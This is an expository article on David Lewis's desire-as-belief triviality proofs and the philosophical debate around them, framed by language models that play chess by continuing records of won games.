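# The Desire-as-Belief Triviality Results and AI Models That Act by Conditioning on Success

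## Belief, desire and how decision theory measures them

Philosophers and decision theorists usually explain an action by a belief and a desire. For example, a woman walks to the shop because she wants milk and believes that the shop sells it. This kind of explanation fits some computer programs badly. Chess players record their games as text, move by move, under a heading that can include the result. A language model, which is a program that predicts how a text continues, can extend such a record. If the heading gives White as the winner and the model predicts well, the moves it writes for White will tend to be those of a winner, so the model can be used to play decent chess. Does the model want to win, or does it only predict what happens in games that White won?

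*The Chess Transformer* (2020) describes one such program, a version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 that learned from chess records that each begin with the game's result. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) found that a later OpenAI model played chess well although nobody had designed it for the game, and he describes it as continuing a game record rather than playing to win. Engineers also use the idea deliberately in success conditioning, which *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) calls a widely used technique. They collect records of a system's behaviour, pick out those that ended well and train the system to imitate the actions in them.

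The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1988, and again in 1996, that if a rational agent learns in the standard way, its degree of desire for a thing cannot in general equal its degree of belief that the thing is good. An AI system that acts by predicting success looks at first like the kind of agent Lewis ruled out. Whether it is one depends on what belief and desire are, and on how decision theory measures them.

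### What moves people to act

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) defends a thesis about motivation that he calls Humean, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. It holds that we are "moved entirely by desire" and that belief only guides how we pursue what we desire. A person does what would serve her desires if her beliefs were true. Without desires, no belief, however firm, would move her to do one thing rather than another.

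Lewis's opponent, the anti-Humean, offers a case. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane, because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. A belief about the good seems to have moved you against your desire. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. Your desire to have Neiss down the corridor is warm, because you feel enthusiasm at the prospect. Your desire to hire the best candidate comes without that enthusiasm, but it is still a desire, and it is the one you acted on.

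The reply protects the Humean thesis by widening the word "desire". But if every state that moves a person counts as a desire, no example of conduct could ever refute the claim that only desires move us. The anti-Humean can grant the wide use of the word and ask where the cold desire came from. Perhaps the belief that hiring Meane would be good was enough to produce it. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) reports that Lewis himself understood anti-Humeanism this way, as the view that there is a necessary connection between believing a thing good and desiring it. In the paper's example, someone who truly believes that it would be good to help an old lady across the street will necessarily want to help her.

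The two positions draw on different accounts of desire, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). On the most widely held account, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. On another, which may go back to Socrates, to desire something is simply to believe it good. A well-known difficulty for the action-based account is that an expectation can bring about the expected outcome without any desire for it, which matters for machines that act on predictions. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and whose nerves then dispose her to serve in just that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, even though she does not want one.

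In his 1996 sequel, *Desire as belief II*, Lewis (1999) restates Hume's remark that reason is "the slave of the passions" in terms that allow for calculation. He takes "passion" to mean desire, whether calm or heated, and "reason" to mean the faculty that regulates belief. Since desire and belief both come in degrees, he restates the thesis as the claim that our actions "serve our values according to our credences". A credence is a degree of belief, and a value, in this sense, is a degree of desire. Both attach to propositions, which Lewis treats as classes of fully specified possibilities. For example, the proposition that Meane gets the job is the class of all such possibilities in which Meane gets it.

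### Direction of fit

One popular way to tell belief from desire comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a list of things to buy, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up word for word the same. But if the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, Anscombe wrote, the mistake is "not in the list but in the man's performance"; if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) adds that the detective corrects the mistake by changing what he has written, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket. Later philosophers named this difference direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, while the aim of a desire is to make the world fit it.

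Michael Smith, a defender of the Humean view, tried in 1994 to turn the picture into a definition. When a person has a perception that it is not raining, a belief that it is raining tends to disappear, while a desire that it rain tends to last and disposes her to make it rain if she can.

*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp 2001) gives counterexamples to Smith's definition. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. To count her state as a belief, Smith would have to add that the person takes the perception to be accurate. But taking a perception to be accurate is already having a belief, so the definition would rely on the notion it was meant to define. Another example is Sue, who roots for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, but stops whenever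 they start to lose. Her wish for them to win is a desire, even though it gives way to contrary facts much as a belief would. Sobel and Copp think a definition in terms of how the two states *ought* to respond fares no better. Saying that beliefs ought to be true whereas desires need only be satisfied assumes the difference between truth and satisfaction that the direction-of-fit metaphor was meant to explain.

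These objections count against direction of fit as a definition, but not against Anscombe's observation about where the mistake lies, which is enough to show why the chess program is puzzling. During training, its developers compare the moves it predicts with the moves real players made and adjust the model where the two differ, just as the detective corrects his list when it doesn't match what the shopper bought. When the model plays, the move it predicts becomes the move on the board. The record of the game therefore can't differ from the prediction, and the prediction now guides action as the shopper's list does.

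### Credence and conditionalization

Decision theory does not need a definition of belief or desire. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) describe the framework that Lewis used, which represents a rational agent's state of mind with two functions, one for credences and one for degrees of desire, that obey different rules.

The credence function, P, assigns each proposition a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Its main rule is that credences in propositions that exclude each other add up. Suppose that someone is about to replay an old chess game whose course she does not know. She divides her credence over four possibilities:

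| | White wins | White does not win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White castles | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| White does not castle | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Her credence that White wins is 0.36 + 0.14 = 0.50. She also has conditional credences, which measure how likely one thing is on the supposition of another. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(X given E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

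For her, P(White wins given White castles) is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60. Reversing the order changes the result, since P(White castles given White wins) is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. A program continuing the record of a White victory would need this second figure. The ratio is undefined when P(E) is 0.

So far these numbers describe a single moment. Under conditionalization, someone who learns E, and nothing more, should replace each credence P(X) with P(X given E). If she turns a page and sees that White castled, she discards the bottom row and divides the remaining credences by 0.60. Her credence in a White win rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The ratio between the two remaining possibilities is still 36 to 24, since what she learned doesn't favour either over the other. The order in which she learns two facts makes no difference, and learning the same fact again changes nothing. Both features follow from the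 arithmetic, and Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, rest their versions of Lewis's argument on them.

Evidence often falls short of certainty, and the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey gave a more general rule for such cases. If a smudged page raises her credence that White castled from 0.60 to only 0.90, she keeps her two conditional credences in a White win, which are 0.60 if White castled and 0.14 / 0.40 = 0.35 if not, and averages them with the new weights. Her new credence in a White win is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.575. Lewis's first proof used this rule, and his second used the simpler one.

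### Desirability

For degrees of desire Lewis took over a function that Jeffrey introduced in 1965. The desirability of a proposition A, written V(A), measures how welcome the news would be that A is true. There are usually several ways for A to be true, some better than others, so Jeffrey takes an average. Divide the possibilities into cases S, exactly one of which must hold. Then

V(A) = the sum, over all cases S, of P(S given A) × V(A and S)

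Each case counts for as much as it is likely, given A.

In an example from Russell and Hawthorne, someone flipped a coin and put $100 in Box A if it landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. Box B contains $80. One of the boxes is yours, and you have not seen the coin. Suppose that each dollar counts for one unit of desirability and that learning which box you have tells you nothing about the coin. The news that you have Box A then has desirability 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and the news that you have Box B has desirability 80. You should hope for Box B even if the coin in fact landed heads and Box A contains more money, because V measures how desirable something is given your beliefs and values, and you do not know how the coin landed.

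Desirability therefore changes with credence. If you learn that the coin landed heads, V(Box A is yours) rises from 50 to 100, although you like money no more than before. If a hint instead made you 80% confident of heads, it would rise to 80, and you would be indifferent between the boxes.

The formula also gives a desirability to propositions that are certain, such as that two and two make four. This desirability is how good you expect things to be on your present information. If each box is equally likely to be yours, it is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65. News that you have Box B raises it to 80, and news that you have Box A lowers it to 50. In general, V(A) is how good you would expect things to be just after conditionalizing on A, and in this sense it measures the value of news.

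The chess reader can use the same formula. If she cares only that White wins, she can assign the value 1 to every possibility in which White wins and 0 to every other. The desirability of White's castling is then 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60, which equals her credence that White wins given that White castles. When only one yes-or-no matter counts, a degree of desire equals a conditional degree of belief.

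A Humean can accept all of this. The rules fix how the desirability of an uncertain prospect depends on the desirability of its more specific cases, but not what anyone must ultimately want. Someone could prefer an empty box to $100 without breaking any of them. Hájek and Pettit make the general point that the theory is compatible with Hume's doctrine unless one adds the requirement that certain beliefs come with certain desires.

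### Good news and good effects

Desirability in Jeffrey's sense is evidential, because the weights P(S given A) reflect what A is a sign of, whether or not A brings it about. In most ordinary cases, as *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* notes, the act that would be the best news is also the act that does the most good. These are different acts in Newcomb's Problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, you may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Suppose that its predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Then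 taking one box has desirability 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both has desirability 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. Yet your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, and whatever is there, taking both leaves you $1,000 richer than taking one. Causal decision theorists therefore rank acts by a different quantity, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper called U, for utility. It weights each outcome by how likely the act would be to bring it about, and its value is $1,000 higher for taking both boxes.

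Lewis was a causal decision theorist and would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He still used V when he wrote about desire and belief because, as Hájek and Pettit explain, he was asking how desirable a state of affairs is rather than how choiceworthy an act is. A million dollars is highly desirable even to someone who will probably never find it in the opaque box because she habitually takes both.

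## What the desire-as-belief thesis claims

Lewis wrote the anti-Humean's connection between believing a thing good and desiring it as an equation between the two functions of decision theory:

V(A) = P(good-A)

Here good-A is the proposition that A is good, which Lewis wrote as an A with a small ring, or "halo", above it. If you are 70% confident that hiring Meane would be good, you should desire to degree 0.7 that Meane gets the job. "Good" is the most natural reading of the ring, but Hájek and Pettit point out that it could also stand for "right", and the equation fits either reading.

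### One proposition for every state of mind

The equation becomes a definite claim only once we specify whose credences and desires it covers and where good-A comes from. Lewis did this in 1996. He wrote that there is a function that assigns to any proposition A a proposition good-A such that, necessarily, the equation holds for any distribution of credence. The function fixes good-A first, so the same good-A must satisfy the equation for every rational state of mind, whoever is in it and whatever that person has learned.

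Lewis's thesis requires a single proposition, good-A, in which every rational reader's credence equals the desirability of A, both before and after she learns something new. The chess reader cares only that White wins, and the desirability of White's castling is 0.60 for her. Her credence that White castles also happens to be 0.60, so for the moment "White castles" could serve as its own good-A. When she turns the page and sees that White castled, her credence in castling rises to 1 but its desirability stays at 0.60, so the two no longer match. "White wins" matches only after she turns the page, when her credence in it rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Lewis remarked that if we could choose a new proposition for each state of mind, the task would be almost trivial, since we would need only some proposition with the right credence.

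Hájek and Pettit think the word "necessarily" adds nothing, because an equation that holds for every credence function a rational agent could have already has no possible exceptions. They also mention desires explicitly, where Lewis mentioned only credences, because decision theory derives the two together from an agent's preferences. The full thesis is that for every A there is a good-A such that, for every rational agent with credence function P and desire function V, V(A) = P(good-A).

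The two functions also need a common scale. Credences run from 0 to 1, while the desirabilities in the example of the two boxes ran from 0 to 100. The thesis can apply only to desirabilities that have an upper and a lower limit, so that we can rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Dividing by 100 gives Box A a desirability of 0.5 and Box B one of 0.8. The obvious candidate for good-A is that the coin landed heads, which has a credence of 0.5. It is harder to find a candidate for Box B, because you know that it contains $80, and it is hard to see what about it you could be only 80% sure of.

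Squeezing also makes the thesis depend partly on a choice of units. An agent who satisfies the equation on one scale will violate it on another that represents the same preferences. Hájek and Pettit compare this to the claim that water freezes at 0 degrees, which is true on one temperature scale and false on other, equally good ones. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that the thesis itself selects a scale, on which what is certainly bad has desirability 0 and what is certainly good has desirability 1.

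### Identity, connection or requirement

Desires might match beliefs about goodness so exactly because they are the same states. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, understands Lewis's opponent in this way. Decision theory describes a role for belief and a role for desire, and the opponent thinks that beliefs about how good things are play the role of desires. Wanting rain to a certain degree would then be believing, to that degree, that rain would be good. Williams adds that some expressivists would arrive at the same equation differently. They think a person who calls rain good is expressing a desire for it, so what we describe as her belief about goodness is really a desire.

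Someone could also hold that belief and desire are distinct but always occur together. Lewis preferred to speak this way, of desires necessarily connected to beliefs, but he saw no real difference between this and speaking of states that are both beliefs and desires.

Bradley and Stefánsson think the thesis is interesting only as the claim that a rational person's desires match her beliefs about what is good, though other people's may not. Their reason, which they credit to the philosopher Ruth Weintraub, is that if the thesis described people in general, ordinary experience of confused desires would refute it without any need for decision theory. The claim about rationality is also the weakest of these claims. If desires were beliefs about goodness, nobody, rational or not, could have one without the other. A proof that rational people cannot always satisfy the equation would therefore count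 against all of these claims.

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the thesis is no longer anti-Humean if it is read as a requirement of rationality. They cite Michael Smith's remark that Humeans can accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together. For example, a Humean can call it irrational to believe that helping would be good without wanting to help, as long as she holds that the belief alone won't motivate anyone to help.

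Hájek and Pettit, by contrast, attribute to Hume himself the doctrine that no belief rationally requires any desire, even in a perfectly rational agent. Anyone who accepts the equation as a requirement of rationality must reject that doctrine. A Humean can therefore accept the thesis if Humeanism is a view about what moves people, as Smith's is, but not if it is a view about what rationality requires of them.

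Lewis also thought that the thesis would support objectivism in ethics, because if there were propositions about goodness, some would presumably be true, and those would be objective truths. Graham Oddie, a defender of realism about value, replied that the propositions might all be indeterminate. Bradley and Stefánsson add that they might all be false, both those of the form "A is good" and those of the form "A is not good". Bertrand Russell similarly held that, since France has no king, "The present king of France is bald" and "The present king of France is not bald" are both false. If all propositions about goodness were false, a rational person who knew this would desire nothing, which is odd but not contradictory.

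Good-A might mean only that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires, not that A is objectively good. Many subjectivists would agree that a rational person wants a thing to the degree that she believes it will satisfy her. If Lewis's proofs succeed, they also refute this version, unless the subjectivist denies that a rational person can be unsure what would satisfy her.

### The ideal of harmony

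Oddie argued in 1994 that realists about value have a particular reason to want the thesis to be true. Realists hold that judgements about what is good are beliefs, and that some of these beliefs are true. As Williams explains the argument, even realists who don't think such a belief motivates anyone by itself may well want to hold up as an ideal a person who has true beliefs about the good and desires each thing to the degree that she believes it good, as the equation describes. If no rational agent can satisfy the equation, then even an ideal agent must either be irrational or have desires that don't match her own values.

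Oddie thought that Lewis's argument, if sound, would come as close as any argument could to a "reductio of realism about value", but he argued that it is not sound. Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's results and still think that several positions worth calling realist are consistent with them.

Williams notes that Lewis's proofs concern what happens when an agent learns something, so they do not rule out her desires matching her beliefs about goodness at a single moment. The realist's worry would have to be that the match is lost when she next learns something. This is still a serious worry, because we would not expect a person to move further from the ideal merely by learning more.

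### Ann and Bob

Bradley and Stefánsson also object to the thesis with an example that does not involve learning. You are sailing with two good friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. Without help they will both drown, and whether one survives does not affect whether the other does. You care about them equally. You are almost certain, say 95%, that it would be good if Ann survived, and just as certain about Bob. By the thesis, the desirability of Ann's survival is 0.95. But you find it about twice as desirable that both survive as that only one does, so the desirability of both surviving is about 1.9. By the thesis, your credence that it would be good if both survived must then also be about 1.9, but no credence can exceed 1.

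A credence measures how sure you are, while a desire measures how much something matters to you. Williams points out that the phrase "believing that p is good to a degree" is ambiguous, because the degree may apply to the belief or to the goodness. If things can only be good or not good, the equation has to express a large good as a confident belief and a small good as a hesitant one. This is why Box B caused difficulty, since $80 is a middling prize that you have no doubts about.

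Bradley and Stefánsson consider several ways to defend the thesis. One is to deny that you can rationally be so sure that saving Ann would be good. To leave room for a desire twice as strong, your credence would have to be at most 0.5, so you could be no surer of this than that a fair coin will land heads. With six friends in the water, it could be at most one in six. Another defense is to lower the desirability of saving Ann but not the credence. However, the thesis makes the two equal, so the credence falls as well.

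The thesis could still be true if it were irrational to find saving both so much better than saving one. Suppose that the desirabilities are 0.90 for saving Ann alone and 0.95 for saving both. Saving both is then only about 6% more desirable than saving Ann alone, yet someone who had just pulled Ann out of the water would still take considerable risks for Bob. The ratio can change in special cases, such as when Ann and Bob hate each other or you would feel guilty for having chosen between them. But the thesis requires that everyone, to be rational, treat the second life as worth almost nothing extra, and it is hard to see why they should.

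A more technical reply is that "twice as desirable" is meaningless. Decision theorists can usually move the zero point of a desirability scale without changing the preferences it represents, and moving it changes all such ratios, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Bradley and Stefánsson call this objection half correct. It would work if the zero point could be moved, but the thesis fixes it at what is certainly bad. If it is certainly bad that both friends drown, then finding it twice as desirable to save both as to save Ann means being indifferent between Ann's certain survival and an even chance that both survive or neither does. Many reasonable people would be indifferent. The thesis is supposed to hold for every rational agent, so one permissible attitude that violates it is enough to refute it.

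The case refutes a thesis with only two levels of goodness. It doesn't refute versions with many levels, because you can then be almost certain that saving Ann would be good and that saving both would be much better.

### Who holds the thesis

Weintraub objected in 2007 that no sensible anti-Humean would endorse Lewis's formulation. Daskal agreed in 2010 and proposed a different one that he argued avoids arguments like Lewis's. Part of the difficulty is Jeffrey's measure of desirability. Bradley and Stefánsson note that this measure, as usually interpreted, makes a thing's desirability depend on how probable the thing already is, and an ethical objectivist may well refuse to let beliefs about goodness depend on that probability.

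Broome had already denied in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) that either side needs the thesis. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, he argues that an anti-Humean has no reason to equate degrees of desire with degrees of belief, since she can say that some desires result from beliefs alone.

In 1988 Lewis set out to answer only "one sort of opponent", not every anti-Humean, although Hájek and Pettit think that by 1996 he had come to treat this opponent as the only serious one. The complaint that he attacked a straw man is fair if someone presents his proofs as a general victory for Hume, but Williams finds it unhelpful. Anti-Humeans believe in some systematic relation between desires and beliefs about the good, and many of them accept decision theory as an account of how belief and desire work together. Lewis's equation is the most natural way to express that relation in decision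 theory. If it fails, anti-Humeans need another way to express the relation, and until they find one, decision theorists cannot study how an anti-Humean agent would choose.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* (2017), the philosopher Alex Gregory defends a related thesis that does not use the equation. He proposes that to desire to do something just is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it, meaning that something counts in favour of doing it. If you want to read Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, you believe that there is a reason to read it, perhaps that it would be fun. If some beliefs are desires, as Gregory proposes, then three claims that seem to conflict can all be true: moral judgements are beliefs, they can move us to act, and only desires can move us to act.

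Anscombe's shopping list suggests the objection that one state can't be both a belief and a desire, because beliefs should fit the world and the world should fit desires. Gregory answers that a state can have both directions of fit as long as they concern different propositions. For example, a woman's belief that she has a reason to see the dentist should fit the facts about her reasons, and what she then does should fit the belief.

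Other objections concern people whose desires and judgements seem to diverge. Sally knows that she has excellent reasons to stop smoking, but she goes on smoking. Gregory says that she does want to stop, which is why she finds her situation frustrating, but that she lacks motivation. He argues that desire can motivate people without always doing so, just as beer can make people drunk but doesn't always. Amy, a heroin addict, craves a drug that she thinks she has very little reason to take. Gregory suggests that a weak desire may be producing far more motivation than it should, or that a compulsion, not a desire, is driving her. He would say that cats that seem to want milk either have a minimal grasp of reasons or have drives instead of desires. Gregory therefore protects his view partly by narrowing the meaning of "desire", whereas Lewis widened it to protect his.

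Gregory ties desire to beliefs about reasons, which helps with an old counterexample to views that tie it to beliefs about goodness. Some philosophers imagine a Satan who wants to do things because they are bad. Gregory can say that this Satan takes the badness of an act as a reason to do it.

Much of the later debate concerns evidence. Beliefs respond to evidence, and Gregory thinks that desires do too. If you want to vote Conservative, someone might talk you out of it by showing you that there is no good reason to. The main rival theory compares desires to perceptual appearances. It holds that what you desire seems good to you, as a stick in water looks bent even when you know that it is straight. Baker explains in *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire* that the comparison is attractive because desires often persist after we have judged their objects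 worthless, much as optical illusions persist. Gregory replies with an example in which his desires followed his beliefs about two films rather than how the films appeared to him. The trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* looked thrilling, but reviewers and friends said that the film was terrible, and he did not much want to see it. The trailer for *The King's Speech* looked dull, but they praised the film, and he wanted to go.

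Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021) develops the theory at length. Milona (2022), reviewing it in *Mind*, offers a harder case. Someone who has been working in the hot sun feels strongly inclined to drink from a vat of paint because its colour and creamy texture remind her of a strawberry smoothie. She knows that it would taste awful and is convinced that she has no reason to drink it. Gregory could say that she also believes, inconsistently, that she has a weighty reason to drink it, but Milona doubts that people with such inclinations are so incoherent. Gregory could also say that she is merely thirsty, but she is drawn to the paint by how it looks. Milona would call her inclination a desire.

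In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) sides with the rival theory and argues that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence. In McCormack's account, how valuable something appears depends on how a person already represents it, so appearances of value are partly under rational control. A bad review, for example, could make a film seem less appealing by changing what you expect to see in it. The account also allows for desires that resist evidence, such as the wish to drink the paint, which Gregory has to explain away. Others give desires a standard of correctness without identifying them with beliefs about reasons. Allan Hazlett, for example, holds that a desire is accurate only if its object is good. Gregory (2026) reviews Hazlett's 2024 book favourably in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*.

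Gregory postpones discussing Lewis's proof in his 2017 article, but the theory in his book differs from Lewis's equation in a way that affects whether the proof applies. According to Milona, Gregory takes the strength of a desire to depend on how weighty the person believes the reason to be, not on how confident she is that there is one. This theory can handle the case of Ann and Bob, since you can be equally sure that you have a reason to save one friend and a reason to save both, while believing that the reason to save both is twice as weighty. A proof that V(A) cannot always equal P(good-A) therefore does not directly refute the theory. However, Lewis extended his 1988 argument to goodness that comes in degrees, and the extended argument might also apply to a numerical version of Gregory's theory.

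Campbell also holds that desires are a kind of belief, and that belief can play every role usually assigned to desire. In *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (2017), he argues that Lewis's proof is unsound because it depends on an assumption that we can prove false from principles Lewis accepted. He remarks that most of Lewis's critics instead grant that the argument is sound and try to limit its implications.

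## The triviality proofs, step by step

Lewis published two proofs against the desire-as-belief thesis. Hájek and Pettit report that by 1996 he considered the earlier one "needlessly complicated". He replaced it with one that takes a few lines and some simple arithmetic.

### The proof of 1996

Suppose the thesis is true of every rational person, both before and after she learns something. Let P and V be one such person's current credences and desirabilities, and let P′ and V′ be what they become if she learns A. Williams and Campbell set out the proof as follows.

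1. The thesis holds before she learns anything, so V(A) = P(good-A).
2. It still holds after she learns A, so V′(A) = P′(good-A).
3. She learns by conditionalization, so P′(good-A) = P(good-A given A).
4. By Invariance, learning A does not change the desirability of A, so V′(A) = V(A).
5. Therefore P(good-A) = P(good-A given A). Lewis calls this Independence.
6. Independence must hold in every rational state of mind, including the one she would reach by learning "A or good-A" instead. But except in trivial cases, this evidence raises P(good-A) and leaves P(good-A given A) unchanged. Independence then fails, and the thesis fails with it.

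Invariance looks natural because Jeffrey's formula already calculates V(A) on the supposition that A is true. For example, the desirability of White's castling was 0.60 both before and after the chess reader saw the move. But Bradley and Stefánsson think Invariance is false, and without it we cannot derive Independence.

To see how the last step works, let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and suppose that you have no idea whether Meane will get it or whether that would be good. Your credences are:

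| | Hiring Meane would be good | Hiring Meane would not be good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Meane does not get the job | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

P(good-A) is 1/2, and P(good-A given A) is 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is also 1/2, so Independence holds. The department's secretary, who knows the result and is an excellent judge of philosophers, then tells you that Meane got the job or hiring Meane would have been good, or both. This rules out only the bottom right cell, and the other three remain equally likely, at 1/3 each. Your credence that hiring Meane would be good rises to 2/3, but your credence in the same claim given that Meane got the job is 1/3 divided by 2/3, which is still 1/2.

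The two probabilities now differ because the excluded cell lies outside the top row. Excluding it can't change the proportions within that row, which determine P(good-A given A). But it removes a possibility in which hiring Meane would not be good, so P(good-A) rises. According to the thesis, you should now desire Meane's appointment to degree 2/3. If you then heard that Meane had got the job, you should desire it to degree 1/2. But by Invariance, that news should not change your desire.

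Other evidence has the same effect. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) suppose you learn that A and good-A are not both true. This removes the top left cell, so P(good-A given A) falls to 0 while P(good-A) falls only to 1/3.

Hájek and Pettit argue that the thesis fails even if desires need only be close to beliefs about goodness, because the two sides of Independence can differ greatly, in either direction. Suppose you give Meane a 1% chance of getting the job and think it 10% likely that hiring Meane would be good, with neither bearing on the other. The secretary's remark would then raise your credence that hiring Meane would be good from 10% to about 92%, but your credence in this given that Meane got the job would stay at 10%. Requiring only that desires be proportional to beliefs about goodness also fails, because the same constant multiplies P(good-A) before and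 after you learn A, so it cancels out and leaves Independence as before.

Bradley and List restate the result as a conflict between three claims: the desire for a thing always equals the belief that it is desirable, learning that the thing is true never changes the desire for it, and whether a thing is true is sometimes correlated with whether it is desirable. They agree with Lewis that these claims cannot all be true, but add that nobody would plausibly assert all three. Humeans give up the first claim, but its defenders can instead give up one of the other two.

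Williams doubts a different assumption, that a rational person stays rational whichever proposition she conditionalizes on. Even if all learning is conditionalization, some propositions may be impossible to learn on their own. He finds it unclear that anyone could receive purely factual information without any change in her views about what is good. Russell and Hawthorne avoid part of this problem by treating an update as a supposition. For example, anyone can suppose that it is raining and that she will never learn that it is, though nobody could learn this. An anti-Humean could answer that the thesis was only ever about states of mind that people can reach by learning. But this defence would also have to exclude the secretary's remark, which looks like ordinary testimony.

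### Opinionation or indifference

Philosophers call such proofs triviality results because they leave the thesis true only in cases too special to be interesting. Lewis wrote that the thesis "collapses into contradiction" except in trivial cases. Williams notes in a footnote that the proof works as long as all four cells have positive probability, so the trivial cases are those in which at least one cell has probability zero.

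Given Independence, the probability of each cell is its row total multiplied by its column total, so a cell is empty only if its whole row or whole column is. If a row is empty, you are already certain whether Meane gets the job, and if a column is empty, you are already certain whether hiring Meane would be good. The thesis can therefore hold only when you are already certain about at least one of these.

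In 1995, Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi published a simpler version of the original proof, titled with its conclusion, "Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference". An opinionated person is certain what the world is like, and an indifferent one finds nothing more desirable than anything else. Collins (1996) explains in *Supposition and Choice* that if someone is neither, we can always find a proposition for which enough of the cells are occupied.

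Suppose there is also a third candidate, any of the three might be hired, and you would prefer Neiss to Meane. Let A be the proposition that either Neiss or Meane gets the job. You are not certain of A, because the third candidate might get it. The desirability of A is an average of two different numbers from 0 to 1, so it is strictly between 0 and 1. According to the thesis, your credence that A is good must equal this desirability, so you are also uncertain whether A is good. All four cells are occupied, so the proof applies. Three possibilities and one preference are enough to violate the thesis, though you could still satisfy it if only two possibilities remained.

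Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the 1995 proof also relies on Invariance.

Collins describes an even simpler thesis, that you desire A to degree x just when you are certain that A is good to degree x. This thesis fails even before anyone learns anything. Suppose you are evenly divided between thinking that the goodness of A is 0.9 and thinking that it is 0.1. Averaging the two gives you a degree of desire of 0.5, so you should be certain that the goodness of A is exactly 0.5, which you have already ruled out. The statistician Leonard Savage had earlier used this argument against probabilities of probabilities and credited it to Max Woodbury. Only a person with no doubts about how good things are could satisfy the thesis. Lewis's equation replaces certainty with degrees of belief and so seems to allow for doubt, but the 1995 theorem shows that it allows for only a little.

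Collins does not take the theorem as a victory for Hume. He borrows a distinction from Christine Korsgaard. Some sceptics about practical reason criticise particular proposed principles. Others, whom she calls motivational sceptics, think we can know before looking at any proposal that reason alone never moves anyone. Collins doubts that the logic of belief and desire alone could establish this, and he prefers to look for a false premise in the proof. Even if all the premises were true, the proof would refute only one kind of anti-Humean, so it would not establish motivational scepticism.

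### Evidence short of certainty

Each update so far has made you certain of something. Lewis's 1988 proof uses Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence to show that the thesis also fails when evidence only makes you more or less confident. As Hájek and Pettit explain, when evidence changes your confidence in some proposition E, P(good-A) changes as a linear function of that confidence, while V(A) changes as one linear function divided by another. Except in special cases, the two can't be equal at every level of confidence.

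An example with chess shows the mismatch. A reader wants White to win but does not know which of two players, one strong and one weak, had the white pieces. The strong player castles in 80% of her games as White and wins every game in which she does. The weak player castles in 20% of his and loses every one of those. The desirability of White's castling is therefore the probability that White is the strong player, given that White castles. If x is the reader's credence that the strong player has White, then

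V(White castles) = 0.8x / (0.8x + 0.2(1 − x))

Suppose faint clues in the handwriting raise x from 0.25 to 0.50 and then to 0.75. The desirability of castling goes from 0.57 to 0.80 and then to 0.92, rising by 0.23 at the first clue but only 0.12 at the second. Under Jeffrey's rule, the credence in any fixed proposition must change by the same amount both times, because x does. So no proposition can serve as good-A at all three points, even though the reader was never certain who had White.

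The mismatch arises because the formula divides by the probability that White castles, which changes with x. It disappears in two special cases. If both players castled equally often, the divisor would be constant and the desirability would change linearly with x. If both did equally well after castling, the clues would not change the desirability at all.

Bradley and Stefánsson note that Lewis needed Invariance in this proof only for fully specified possibilities. The clues change how likely each complete course of the game is, but not how good it would be. Hájek and Pettit sum up the result by saying that anyone who adheres to the thesis is "epistemically paralysed", unable to change her mind by the Bayesian rules.

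In *Belief, Desire, and Revision* (1988), Collins extended the attack to a qualitative version of desire-as-belief, one that does not measure beliefs and desires by degrees. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, he showed that this version is inconsistent with plausible constraints on how beliefs should change. An anti-Humean therefore cannot blame the trouble entirely on the precision of Lewis's equation. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Alex Byrne and Hájek tested Lewis's case under rival versions of decision theory. They proved a stronger form of Lewis's 1996 result, but thought an anti-Humean might escape it, for instance by replying that it applies only to "hyper-idealised" rational agents.

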